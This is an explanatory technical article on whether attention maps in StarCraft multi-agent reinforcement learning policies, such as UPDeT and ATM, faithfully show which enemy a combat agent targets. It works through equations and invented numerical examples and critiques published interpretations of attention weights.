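# Attention weights as evidence of which units a multi-agent combat policy is acting on

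## How a combat agent computes attention over teammates and enemies

Multi-agent reinforcement learning methods train several programs, called agents, to act as a team through trial and error. Each agent receives a numerical description of its surroundings and picks an action, and training gradually shifts its choices towards those that earn the team more reward. Researchers often test these methods in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit and chooses at every step whether to move or shoot, and which enemy to shoot.

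Many combat agents' networks contain an attention layer, which assigns weights to the teammates and enemies in view before the network scores the possible actions. The weights lie between 0 and 1, and researchers often plot them as a heatmap, called an attention map, whose rows and columns stand for units. Readers may take a bright cell in an enemy's column as a sign that the agent is acting on that enemy. How well the map supports this interpretation depends on how the network computes the weights and what it does with them afterwards.

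### The battle

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, perhaps the most popular of these test beds. It drops the full game's economy and construction and keeps only battles between two armies, in 14 scenarios. Each allied unit follows its own policy, a network that chooses an action based on what that unit observes. The game's scripted opponent controls the enemy army at the "very difficult" level. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the allies.

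An agent sees only the units within a circle of radius 9 around its own unit. For each one, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield (if any) and unit type. It also receives the last actions of the teammates in view and some information about the terrain. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight environment modelled on SMAC, also lists whether the agent's unit can attack each enemy at that moment. SMAC fills a unit's place in the observation with zeros if the unit is dead or out of sight, so an agent cannot tell a teammate that is out of sight from a dead one.

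A living agent can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack enemy *j*, where *j* is the enemy's number. With three enemies, it has at most eight actions. A dead agent can take only a ninth action, "no-op". An agent can attack only living enemies within its shooting range, which is 6. At each step, SMAC supplies a mask that lists the legal actions, and it halts with an error if an agent picks an illegal one. More than half of the area an agent can see is outside its shooting range. For example, an enemy 8 units away appears in the observation and can receive a large attention weight, even though the mask rules out attacking it.

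In the ordinary game, an idle unit that comes under fire shoots back without an order. Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this for the allied units, so every shot they fire results from an action a policy chose. Researchers can therefore identify an agent's target from the enemy specified in its attack action.

All allied agents receive the same reward, regardless of which one fired. It grows with the damage the team deals, with bonuses for each kill and for winning the battle, which *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) gives as 10 and 200. The reward favours focus fire, in which several units shoot at one enemy until it dies and then move to the next, because a dead enemy deals no more damage. But too many units can fire at the same enemy. A Marine, the game's basic rifle infantry, has 45 hit points and deals 6 damage with each attack, according to *Value-based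 CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). Three Marines firing together on a fourth bring it down to 9 hit points after two volleys. Two more shots will kill it, so the third Marine would do better to shoot at another enemy. A good choice of target can therefore depend on teammates as much as on enemies, which is one reason to give an agent a layer that weighs both.

Winning is weak evidence that a policy uses its observations. Each SMAC scenario always starts with the same units in the same places. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *SMACv2*, trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's own identity. These policies won as often as policies with the full observation on some scenarios, such as two Stalkers and three Zealots against the same force, but never learned to play well on others, such as five Marines against six. The successor benchmark, SMACv2,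 draws the team members and starting positions at random for each battle, so a memorised sequence of actions no longer works.

### From an observation to tokens

The agent receives its observation as one list of numbers. In the original SMAC experiments, the network processed the whole list together and used a recurrent layer to keep a running summary of earlier steps. Such a network has no separate parts for separate units, so nothing in it can be drawn as a map of units.

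An attention network first cuts the list into pieces. Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026), in *STAIRS-Former*, set out the usual scheme: one piece holds the agent's information about itself, one piece describes each teammate, and one describes each enemy. The network multiplies each piece by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant vector, called the bias. The result is an entity token, a vector of fixed length that stands for one unit. For enemy *j* the calculation is

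token of enemy *j* = *W* × (features of enemy *j*) + *b*

with the same *W* and *b* for every enemy. Teammates share a second pair, and the agent's own piece has a third. Because the matrices do not depend on how many units there are, the same trained network can run in a battle of three against three or of seven against seven.

Most designs add a history token, a vector that summarizes earlier steps and doesn't represent any particular unit. At each step, the network's output at that token's position becomes the history token for the next step, so the agent can retain some information about an enemy that has moved out of view.

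### From tokens to weights

The attention layer lets each token gather information from all the tokens, including itself. It multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The layer uses a token's query when that token gathers information. The token's key determines how strongly other tokens' queries match it, and its value is the information they receive from it.

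Take the agent's own token as the gatherer. The layer computes the dot product of its query with the key of each token, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. With a query of (1, 2, 0, 1) and a key for enemy 1 of (1, 1, 3, 1), the dot product is 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4. The layer then divides by the square root of the vectors' length, here √4 = 2, which keeps the scores from growing with the size of the network. Next comes the softmax: the layer takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. An invented row for a battle of three against three could look like this:

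| Token gathered from | Dot product | Score (divided by 2) | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own unit | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Teammate 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Teammate 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Enemy 1 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.40 |
| Enemy 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Enemy 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| History | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.15 |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 18.54, gives the weights, so the weights in the row sum to 1. The layer then multiplies each value vector by its weight (0.40 for enemy 1, 0.15 for enemy 2, and so on) and adds the results. This sum is the attention output for the agent's own token.

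Every other token does the same with its own query, which gives one row of weights for each token. Fleuret, in *Attention Mechanisms*, a lecture handout, writes the whole operation in two lines:

*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*D*), row by row

*Y* = *AV*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values as rows, *D* is the length of each query, and *Y* holds the outputs. Researchers draw the matrix *A* as the attention map, in which each row shows how much one token gathers from each of the tokens in the columns.

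The softmax makes the weights in a row depend on one another. If enemy 2's score in the table rose from 1 to 2, the weight on enemy 1 would drop from 0.40 to 0.32 although nothing about enemy 1 had changed. The softmax also gives every unit a weight above zero unless the designers block it. A dead or unseen enemy has only zeros for features, so its token in the scheme above is just the bias *b*, but that token still has a key and gets some weight in every row. Two absent enemies have identical tokens, so they get equal weights within a row. Designers can remove this weight by masking the attention matrix, which Fleuret describes as forcing chosen entries to zero. This mask is separate from SMAC's mask on actions, so a network that only ever takes allowed actions can still give attention weight to dead units.

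### UPDeT on three Marines against three

*UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied this mechanism to SMAC in a form that later work has widely copied. The name stands for Universal Policy Decoupling Transformer, and a transformer is a network made of stacked attention layers. Of the more recent designs, which include the one by Jeon and colleagues, several start from UPDeT's way of dividing the observation and assigning the actions. UPDeT is also an early paper that explicitly reads attention maps from combat as showing an agent's targets.

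In the scenario 3m, three allied Marines face three enemy Marines. Each agent's observation yields one own token, two ally tokens and three enemy tokens, and the history token brings the total to seven. Each token is a vector of 32 numbers. The vectors pass through two layers with three heads each. Each head computes attention with its own query, key and value matrices, so the three heads produce three different sets of weights from the same tokens. The layer combines the heads' outputs and passes each token's result separately through a small feed-forward network. A standard transformer layer also adds each token's incoming vector to its attention output. The second layer repeats this process on the output of the first.

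The output is again seven vectors, one for each position, and the network turns them into Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes a given action now, with later rewards counting for slightly less. UPDeT computes the Q-value for each action from the output at the matching token, rather than computing them all from one pooled summary. This design is called action binding. The output at the agent's own token gives the Q-values for moving and stopping, and the output at each of the three enemy tokens gives the Q-value for attacking that enemy. The network discards the outputs at the two ally tokens, which have no matching action, and carries the output at the history token forward to the next step.

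The ally tokens' final outputs go unused, but these tokens still have an influence because the other tokens have gathered information from them. The binding also determines which rows of the attention map lead to which scores. In the second layer, the own token's row of weights feeds the scores for moving and stopping, while enemy 1's row feeds the score for attacking enemy 1. When Hu and colleagues scrambled the binding, the agents did worse than the recurrent networks that UPDeT was meant to replace.

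The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value among those the mask allows. Suppose attacking enemies 1, 2 and 3 scores 8.1, 8.4 and 9.0, and moving and stopping score lower. If enemy 3 is out of range at a distance of 7, the mask forbids attacking it, so the agent attacks enemy 2. During training, the agent sometimes acts at random to try out alternatives. Hu and colleagues reduce the rate of random actions from 100 to 5 per cent.

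### From the matrices to a printed picture

A published heatmap shows a small part of the attention weights a policy computes. With three heads and two layers, one UPDeT agent in 3m produces six attention matrices at every step, each with seven rows and seven columns. Three living agents produce 18 per step and would produce 450 over a battle of 25 steps. Whoever makes the heatmap has to choose an agent, a step, a layer and a head, or average over some of them.

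Averaging over heads hides disagreement between them. If three heads give enemy 1 weights of 0.90, 0.15 and 0.15, the average is 0.40, the same as if each had given it 0.40. The meaning of a column also depends on the layer. In the first layer, the column for enemy 1 refers to a token built from enemy 1's features alone. By the second layer, the vector at that position also contains information from all the other tokens, so the column label identifies only the unit whose features the vector was first built from.

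The colour scale of an attention plot can also mislead. When attention is spread evenly over seven tokens, each cell has a value of about 0.14. If the plotting program stretches its colours from the smallest to the largest value in each plot, a maximum of 0.18 in one plot looks as bright as a maximum of 0.80 in another. Without a numbered scale, readers can't tell whether the brightest cell is only slightly above its neighbours.

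Jeon and colleagues print nearly raw attention maps, one for each agent, with queries as rows, keys as columns, and the history token included. Hu and colleagues merge the cells of their raw matrix, which they describe as 6 by 6 for 3m, into a smaller grouped matrix and print it beside three moments of one battle. Judging from the cells they cite, the groups are ordered self, enemies, allies. So the cell in row 1, column 2 shows the attention from the agent's own token to the enemies, and the cell in row 2, column 2 shows the enemy tokens' attention to one another and to themselves.

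Grouping hides which enemy received the attention, because all three enemies share one block. The block values also depend on whether the weights in each group are added or averaged. In the invented row above, adding gives 0.15 for self, 0.60 for the enemies and 0.10 for the allies, while averaging gives 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. The enemies lead either way, but by a much smaller margin when the weights are averaged. If all six weights were equal, adding would give 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33, and the enemy block would be brightest only because it combines the most units. Averaging would make all the blocks equal. Hu and colleagues do not state which method they used in their discussion of the figure.

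Hu and colleagues' matrix has six rows, one for each Marine, but by Jeon and colleagues' account of UPDeT, the history token enters the same attention layers, which would add a seventh row and a seventh column. Hu and colleagues do not mention this when they discuss the figure, and the guide to their published code, *Official Implementation of UPDeT*, gives no procedure for drawing the maps. If they cut off the seventh column, the remaining weights in a row no longer sum to 1. In the invented row, they sum to 0.85. If they then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, each weight in a row grew by the same factor, and enemy 1's 0.40 would become 0.47. Neither step changes which unit has the largest weight in a row, but both hide how much the agent drew on its record of the past. Rescaling can also change comparisons between rows, because the history token's share may differ from row to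 row.

### Policy, critic and mixing network

The attention discussed so far is in the policy. Researchers also put attention layers in two other places, and attention maps from those layers look much like the policy's.

Both belong to a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the full state of the battlefield and every agent's observations, to work out how much each agent contributed to their shared reward. After training, each agent must act only on its own observations and history.

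Some algorithms train agents with a critic, a separate network that estimates how good a situation or an action is. The training procedure uses this estimate to make an agent's recent choices more or less likely. A critic can contain attention over all units on the map, including ones the acting agent cannot see.

Others use a mixing network, which combines the agents' separate Q-values into one value for the team. The simplest rule adds them up. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes QMIX, a widely used method that learns a more flexible combination, constrained so that the team value never falls when an agent's own value rises. If each agent takes its own best action, the team therefore takes the best joint action by the network's estimate, and no agent needs the mixing network during the battle. Hu and colleagues trained UPDeT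 with both rules and with a third, QTRAN. They put the attention layers in the agents' own networks and left a centralised counterpart to future work.

Jeon and colleagues use attention in two places. Their agents weigh units with a transformer, and a mixing network called Qatten then uses separate attention to weigh the agents' Q-values. A large weight in Qatten means that an agent's Q-value contributes heavily to the team's total, but it has no bearing on which enemy that agent attacks at that step.

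After training, each agent uses only its policy to choose actions. Deleting the critic or the mixing network at that point would not change what any agent does in a given situation. Attention inside those networks may have shaped what the policy learned, but a map of that attention during a battle shows a calculation that did not affect any action in that battle.

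## What the equations allow an attention weight to show

The policy's attention weights, unlike the critic's, are part of the calculation that chooses the action. But an enemy's features can also affect the score for attacking it without passing through those weights, and a unit with a large weight can contribute very little to any score. Both facts follow from the network's equations, so a reader can check them without looking at any battle.

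### Two routes to an attack score

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer-based Working Memory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Action Parsing*, describe a combat network called Agent Transformer Memory, or ATM. Like UPDeT, it turns each visible unit into a token and uses action binding, but it has three memory tokens where UPDeT has one history token. Yang and colleagues write out the whole layer. With *X* for the tokens that enter it, *M* for the combined attention output of all heads and *Z* for the result, it is

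*R* = LN(*X* + *M*)

*Z* = LN(*R* + ReLU(Linear(*R*)))

LN stands for layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector so that its entries have a standard average and spread. The second line is the small feed-forward network, in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The "*X* +" in the first line is the residual connection, which adds each token's incoming vector to its attention output. An enemy's health and distance therefore stay at that enemy's own position whatever the weights are, and action binding computes the attack score from that position.

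The two routes are easiest to see in a layer with one head and without the normalisation and the feed-forward network. Let *x*ⱼ be the token of enemy *j*, *v*ₖ the value vector of token *k*, and *A*ⱼₖ the weight that token *j* gives to token *k*. ATM computes all its action scores with one shared linear layer, whose coefficients form a vector *u*. Then

score for attacking enemy *j* = *u*·*x*ⱼ + Σₖ *A*ⱼₖ (*u*·*v*ₖ)

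The first term is the direct route, which contains no attention weight, and the second is the route through attention. Even if every token gave enemy *j* a weight of 0.001, the first term would be just as large.

An agent chooses between two enemies by comparing their scores, and the difference between them is

score₁ − score₂ = *u*·(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + Σₖ (*A*₁ₖ − *A*₂ₖ)(*u*·*v*ₖ)

A column of the attention map affects the agent's choice between enemy 1 and enemy 2 only to the extent that its weight differs between their rows. If the two rows are the same, attention does not affect which enemy the agent prefers.

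An agent can always attack the weakest enemy while its attention map stays the same whichever enemy that is. In an invented example, an agent sees one teammate and two enemies, which with its own unit makes four tokens, and every attention weight is 0.25. This would happen if training had left the query matrix at zero, because all the dot products would then be zero. Enemy 1 has 0.9 of its health left and enemy 2 has 0.2. On the direct route, the network scores an attack as 10 times the enemy's missing health, which gives 1 for enemy 1 and 8 for enemy 2. Attention adds the same amount to both, say 2, so the final scores are 3 and 10 and the agent attacks enemy 2. If the two health values were swapped, it would attack enemy 1, and every weight would still be 0.25.

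Attention weights can also be nearly uniform in trained agents, as Jeon and colleagues found in HiSSD, a method that trains UPDeT-style agents on recorded battles.

### If the layer has no bypass

OpenRL's *MAT network*, the code of a different multi-agent transformer, also includes the residual connection. Like ATM, it adds the attention output to the incoming vector before normalising. It is less clear from the published equations whether UPDeT's layers have this connection. Hu (2024), UPDeT's first author, writes each layer in the thesis *Towards a Unified Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* as the attention operation applied to the previous layer's output, with nothing added. However, the same line also leaves out the feed-forward network, so it may be shorthand.

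Even without the bypass, the usual reading of the map would be unreliable, because enemy *j*'s features also determine the query at its token, and that query determines how much it takes from each of the other tokens. The next invented example has no residual connection. The history token's value adds 10 to a score at full weight, and the other tokens' values add nothing.

| Row | Own unit | History | Enemy 1 | Enemy 2 | Attack score |
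|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy 1 (health 0.9) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Enemy 2 (health 0.2) | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.9 |

The network has learned to give weak enemies a query that matches the history token's key. The agent attacks enemy 2 because that enemy is weak, even though the enemy columns have the lowest weights in the table. An agent can therefore choose a target that receives almost no attention weight, with or without the bypass.

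### Weight and contribution

A high attention weight can also overstate how much a token contributes to the output. Keys and values come from different matrices, so a token whose key matches the query well can still have a small value vector.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that enemy 1's row gives a weight of 0.8 to a teammate whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to enemy 2, whose value vector has length 3. The teammate contributes a vector of length 0.08 and enemy 2 contributes one of length 0.6, which is 7.5 times as long even though enemy 2 has only a quarter of the teammate's weight.

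A value vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length, because the score uses *u*·*v*ₖ, the part of the value that lies along the direction the scoring layer measures. A long value vector adds nothing if it is at right angles to *u*, and it lowers the score if it points against *u*. With a weight of 0.6 and *u*·*v*ₖ = −5, for example, the attack's score falls by 3 points. This could be useful in combat when two Marines are already firing at an enemy with 9 hit points left, because a third gains nothing by joining them. A network that has learned this might lower the score for attacking that enemy by giving a large weight, in the enemy's row, to a teammate who is already shooting, in which case the bright cell would mark a reason not to attack.

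Some information changes the scores without changing the choice. If attacking enemy 1, attacking enemy 2 and retreating score 4, 7 and 5, and information the network gathers adds 6 to each, the scores become 10, 13 and 11. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action attacks enemy 2 either way. If the policy instead turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, the probabilities stay the same, because adding a constant to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

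A network that estimates Q-values benefits from information about how the battle is going, because future reward depends heavily on it. An agent facing one surviving enemy can expect a win bonus almost whatever it does next, while an agent facing six cannot. Training makes the network's estimates of future reward more accurate, so a large share of its attention may go to units that show which side is winning but have no bearing on what the agent should do.

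### Three questions about one bright cell

When a researcher points to a bright cell in an attention map and says that the agent is focusing on an enemy, the claim could mean that the network gathered information from that enemy, that the enemy changed the decision, or that the agent is acting on the enemy.

The unit the network gathers the most information from, the units that change its decision, and the unit it attacks can all be different in a single step. Suppose the Marine from the earlier example, whose two teammates are finishing off enemy 1, also faces enemies 2 and 3. Enemy 3 has just come into view at full health, and every row of the map gives it a weight of 0.6. This lowers all the scores by the same amount because the battle has become harder to win, so it doesn't change which action scores highest. The teammates' last actions lower the score for attacking enemy 1, so the agent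 shoots enemy 2 instead. Someone who looked only at the map would name enemy 3 in all three roles.

Each question needs its own evidence. The attention weights bear on the first question, though the value vectors matter as well. To answer the second, a researcher has to change something about a unit and see whether the policy acts differently. The answer may depend on which change the researcher makes, since removing a nearly dead enemy is different from restoring it to full health. The third question needs no attention map in SMAC, because the attack action specifies its target.

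Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review a debate about attention in language models that centred on a similar confusion. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) with separating plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it matches what a person would expect, and faithful if it correctly describes what the network's output depends on. An attention map that is brightest at the enemy under fire is plausible, because a human player would look there. It would be equally plausible if the enemy's features had reached the score entirely by the direct route.

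### Which row feeds which score

In a one-layer network with action binding, the agent's own attention row feeds only the scores for moving and stopping, so it can affect whether the agent shoots but not which enemy it shoots. Many readers still look at this row first, because it seems to show what the agent attends to. To see what attention contributed to the choice of enemy 2 over enemy 1, a reader has to compare those two enemies' rows, including what each gathers from teammates and from the past.

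Even the meaning of "the agent's own row" differs between networks. According to Hu, UPDeT passes the own token's output through one fully connected layer, which scores all the actions that belong to that token. ATM makes a separate copy of the own token for each such action and tags each copy with a number, so moving north and moving south have different rows. Yang and colleagues do this so that each action can draw on different parts of the observation. In SMAC they assign four moves, stopping and "no-op" to the agent's own unit, so there are six copies. When five Marines fight six, an ATM agent therefore has 19 tokens: six copies of itself, four teammates, six enemies and three memory tokens. With even attention, each column would get 0.05, but a researcher who added the six columns for the agent's own unit would get 0.32 and might conclude that the agent attended mostly to itself.

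Other networks compute every action from the own token's output, so the own row in the last layer feeds all the scores, including those for attacks. Yang and colleagues mention this as a common design and reject it because different actions may need different information. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, uses a related design for SMACv2. The agent's own token supplies the only query and gathers separately from teammates, enemies and zones of the map, with a separate softmax for each group. In a battle of three against three, the weights on the two teammates therefore always sum to 1, even if neither teammate matters to the decision. They can show which teammate the agent drew on more, but not whether it drew on teammates more than on enemies. Hong describes the weights as patterns that the architecture exposes, not as causal explanations.

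A small weight is more informative when only the agent's own token gathers information from other tokens. The residual connection then carries forward only the agent's own features, so in a single layer an enemy's features can reach the scores only through attention. If the enemy's weight is close to zero, its value vector contributes almost nothing. However, the network still uses the enemy's features to compute that weight. The same enemy may get a weight of 0.01 at a distance and 0.7 at close range, in which case the agent's choice depends on the enemy being far away.

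Some rows of the attention map can affect the agent's later actions. ATM makes its newest memory token by averaging the outputs at the copies of the agent's own token, and it drops the oldest memory token. UPDeT's history row has a similar function. If one of these rows gathers information about an enemy now, that information can change the agent's target several steps later, when the map may have no bright cell for that enemy.

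### Several heads and several layers

A printed map that averages the heads counts them equally, even though they differ in how much they influence the network. In the equations of Yang and colleagues, the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, so each head's output passes through its own block of that matrix. A head whose block contains only tiny numbers has almost no influence, however sharp its attention weights look.

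A hypothetical example with two heads shows how this affects an average. After multiplication by the learned matrix, a value in head A can change a score by at most 0.1, and a value in head B by at most 2.

| | Weight on enemy 1 | Weight on enemy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average of the heads | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Greatest possible change in the score | 0.29 | 1.61 |

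The averaged map is brighter at enemy 1, although enemy 2 can change the score more than five times as much. Researchers have seen a similar mismatch in language models. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues (2019) removed heads one at a time and found that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important to the model. Kadem and Zheng also point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

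With more than one layer, information about a unit can also reach a token indirectly, through another unit's token. Suppose that in the first layer a teammate's row has a weight of 0.7 on enemy 2, and that in the second layer enemy 1's row has a weight of 0.6 on the teammate and only 0.05 on enemy 2. Most of the information about enemy 2 that reaches enemy 1's token may then come through the teammate's token. If the layers simply passed on weighted values, the indirect path would contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, compared with the second-layer weight of 0.05 that a reader would check.

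In a network with UPDeT's two layers, three heads and seven tokens, and with residual connections, information can travel from an enemy's input token to the output at the same token by 70 routes. Of these, 63 pass through attention in both layers, via any of the seven tokens and any head in each layer. Six use a head in one layer and the residual connection in the other, and one uses the residual connection in both. A single cell of one head's attention map is a factor in only a few of these routes.

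Newer designs add further mixing. Hong's network lets the teammates' tokens exchange information before the agent's own token gathers from them, so a column labeled with one teammate's name may contain much about the others. Jeon and colleagues' network can apply the same layer several times in a row within one step, which produces several attention maps for what they describe as one layer.

### Columns that collect weight

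The attention weights in each row must sum to one, even when no token holds information useful to the head. In that case, trained transformers often put most of the weight on one token, which researchers call an attention sink. On an attention map, the sink appears as a bright vertical stripe because many rows have most of their weight in the same column.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that the same stripe can come from two different calculations. In the first, which they call an adaptive NOP after the computer instruction that does nothing, the sink's value vector is close to zero. A head that puts its weight there adds almost nothing to the token, and the residual connection carries the token forward nearly unchanged. In the second, which they call broadcast, the sink's value vector has an ordinary size, and the head adds roughly the same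 vector to every token that attends to the sink.

They prove how small the value must be in the first case. Suppose every row in some set gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output is never longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than *V*. Then the length of the sink's value is at most

(δ + ε*V*) / (1 − ε)

If the sink's weight is at least 0.9, the outputs are no longer than 0.05 and the values are no longer than 1, then the sink's value can be no longer than 0.17. The other tokens share at most a tenth of the weight, which is too little to cancel a larger vector.

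Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on tasks that required one calculation or the other. When a head had to produce nothing for some tokens and copy the rest, it learned a sink whose value shrank towards zero. When a model had to add information from one token to all the others, the sink's value was about as long as the other tokens' values. They then looked for both kinds of sink in large pretrained vision transformers, which process images as sets of patches. In DINOv2-G, one group of sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual length and another had values of normal length. In the related DINOv2-L, some heads formed a sink for nearly 80 per cent of images while neighbouring heads never did.

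They also tested how changing the sinks affected the network's final description of the image. Setting the value of a NOP-like sink to zero made little difference, but blocking attention to it disrupted the description, presumably because the weight then had to go to tokens with real content. So a unit can receive a large attention weight that the network depends on, even though the unit supplies no information.

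These experiments concern images, and combat agents may behave differently. But the softmax is the same, and in SMAC the natural places for a sink include the history token and the tokens of dead and unseen units, which contain only a learned constant. If the value matrix maps this constant to something near zero, any head can put spare weight on a dead enemy with little effect on its output. A living enemy could also become a sink. Its column would then be bright in every row, including the agent's own, and a researcher could mistake it for the agent's target.

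The difference between two attack scores depends on the difference between their rows. In a broadcast, a column has equal weight in both rows, so it adds the same vector to each, raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, and cancels out of the difference. The size of the value would not reveal this. In a full network, the cancellation is only approximate, because layer normalisation and the feed-forward network can turn the same added vector into somewhat different changes at different tokens.

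### Corrections to the raw weights

Researchers in language processing proposed two widely used corrections in 2020. In *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues applied the head's output matrix to each value vector, multiplied the result by its attention weight, and plotted the length of the product. In the earlier example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this gives 0.08 and 0.6, which puts the two in the right order. It also gives a NOP-like sink a low value. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT, a language model, often gave large weights to separator tokens whose vectors were so short that they contributed little.

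The length of a contribution still leaves out its direction, so the method does not distinguish information that raises an attack score from information that lowers it. It also still gives a broadcast sink a high value, because the vector there is long. The original version left out the residual connection. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues added the residual connection and layer normalisation to their analysis and found that gathering information from other tokens affected the model's internal vectors less than earlier studies had assumed.

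Abnar and Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* introduces attention rollout, which tracks indirect paths across layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, and then multiplies the results from the first layer to the last. If a unit attends to a teammate's token that attended to an enemy in an earlier layer, rollout counts that path towards the enemy. But the method assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of each token's output, when the real share depends on the lengths of the vectors being added. It also uses raw weights, so an attention sink with a near-zero value vector looks as important as any other heavily attended token, and multiplying the layers can spread that error.

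Rollout improves on the raw map in the invented battle where all four weights were 0.25. Each enemy's row now gives 0.625 to that enemy and 0.125 to each of the others, which correctly suggests that an attack score depends mainly on the enemy's own features. But the numbers are the same for the healthy enemy and the weak one, and would be the same in every other battle, so the map still doesn't show which of them the agent will attack.

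### When a weight would be faithful

An attention weight measures how much a unit contributed to a token's output if the network has one layer and one head, there is no residual connection around that layer, and the value vectors are of similar length. Under these fairly strict conditions, a weight of 0.8 in enemy 2's row means that the unit in that column supplied most of what went into the score for attacking enemy 2.

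That answers the question about gathering, but not how the gathered information affects the decision. Values of similar length can have different effects on the score. If *u*·*v*ₖ were 5 for every token, each attack would score exactly 5, because the weights in each row sum to 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any enemy. Attention can influence the choice only if the values affect the scores differently, so a reader needs to know those effects as well as the weights. An enemy's features can also affect the choice through its query, as in the example where a weak enemy's features steered its row towards the history token.

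The combat networks described so far do not meet these conditions. ATM has four heads and a residual connection, and UPDeT has three heads and two layers. A researcher could learn more about the decision by printing the direct term and the product of each weight with its value's effect on the score, which the network already computes or nearly computes. In a full network, the normalisation and feed-forward steps would make this breakdown approximate. Going further requires experiments, in which researchers can replace the weights and check whether the actions change.

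HiSSD comes closest in one respect, since its transformers have a single layer. Jeon and colleagues attribute its nearly uniform attention maps to this, arguing that one layer cannot represent the varied relations between units. They propose a deeper network that applies its layers repeatedly. This is meant to make attention more selective, but it also gives information more paths between tokens, which makes any single weight harder to interpret.

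## Attention maps printed beside single battles

Researchers usually support their readings of attention maps by running a trained policy through one battle, printing the maps from a few steps beside scenes from the game, and describing what the agents were doing. The equations show that a map can mislead, but not how often a trained agent's map does, so examples from real battles could add evidence. Their value depends on what the printed cells contain and how the researchers chose the steps.

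### UPDeT's three stages

*UPDeT* illustrates one battle between two teams of three Marines at moments that Hu and colleagues call Game Start, Attack and Survive. For each moment, they print the grouped attention matrix and name its brightest cell.

| Stage | Brightest cell | Attention it shows | Hu and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game Start | Line 1, column 3 | Own unit to allies | The allies start on the left and have to find the enemies on the right |
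| Attack | Line 2, column 2 | Enemies to enemies | An enemy is in range, so the agent attacks it |
| Survive | Line 1, column 1 | Own unit to itself | The agent's health is low, so staying alive matters most |

They add that in the Attack stage the agent "surprisingly" shoots at the enemy with the lowest health. They take this as a sign of long-term planning, since killing the weakest enemy first reduces the damage the team will suffer later.

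Only the Attack stage matters for identifying targets from a map. If the groups are ordered self, enemies, allies, as the cited cells suggest, the brightest cell in that stage's map shows the enemy tokens' attention to one another and to themselves. This reading would hold even if the figure's axes were swapped, because the cell lies on the diagonal. The agent's own attention to the enemies is in line 1, column 2, which was not the brightest cell at any of the three moments.

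The enemy rows are still relevant because, with action binding, they feed the attack scores. A bright enemy block could mean that the network compares the enemies with one another before it scores the attacks. Hu and colleagues go further and write that the cell indicates an enemy in range, but an agent can see enemies well beyond its shooting range and can give them large weights. The cell also can't identify the target, because it merges the weights for all three enemies. Hu and colleagues must have learned which enemy the agent shot, and that it was the weakest, by watching the game.

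The grouping may also have affected which cell was brightest, because the three cells combine different numbers of raw weights. The table below shows this effect in a six-by-six matrix.

| Block | Raw weights merged | Even attention, weights added | Even attention, weights averaged | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own unit to itself | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Own unit to allies | 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
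| Enemies to enemies | 9 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If Hu and colleagues added the weights in each block, the enemy block would be the brightest in the matrix even when the network attended to everything equally. If they averaged the weights, the enemy block's value couldn't exceed 0.33, because each enemy row's weight is divided among three enemies. An agent's weight of 0.4 on itself would then look brighter than the enemy block, whatever the enemy rows contained.

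Grouping can't explain everything, because the brightest cell changed between the three moments, so the weights must have changed too. That change could just reflect what the agent could see. If the enemies start the battle out of sight, their tokens hold no real information until they come into view. The enemy block could brighten when they appear, whether the agent then attacks, retreats or stands still.

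### The claim of a "strong and clear relation"

Hu and colleagues conclude that UPDeT provides a "strong and clear relation" between attention weights and final strategies. In that discussion, they support the claim with three moments from one battle, explaining each in a way that fits what the agent was doing. They don't say how they chose the battle or the moments. They also don't count how often the agent attacked while another block was brightest, or held its fire while the enemy block was brightest.

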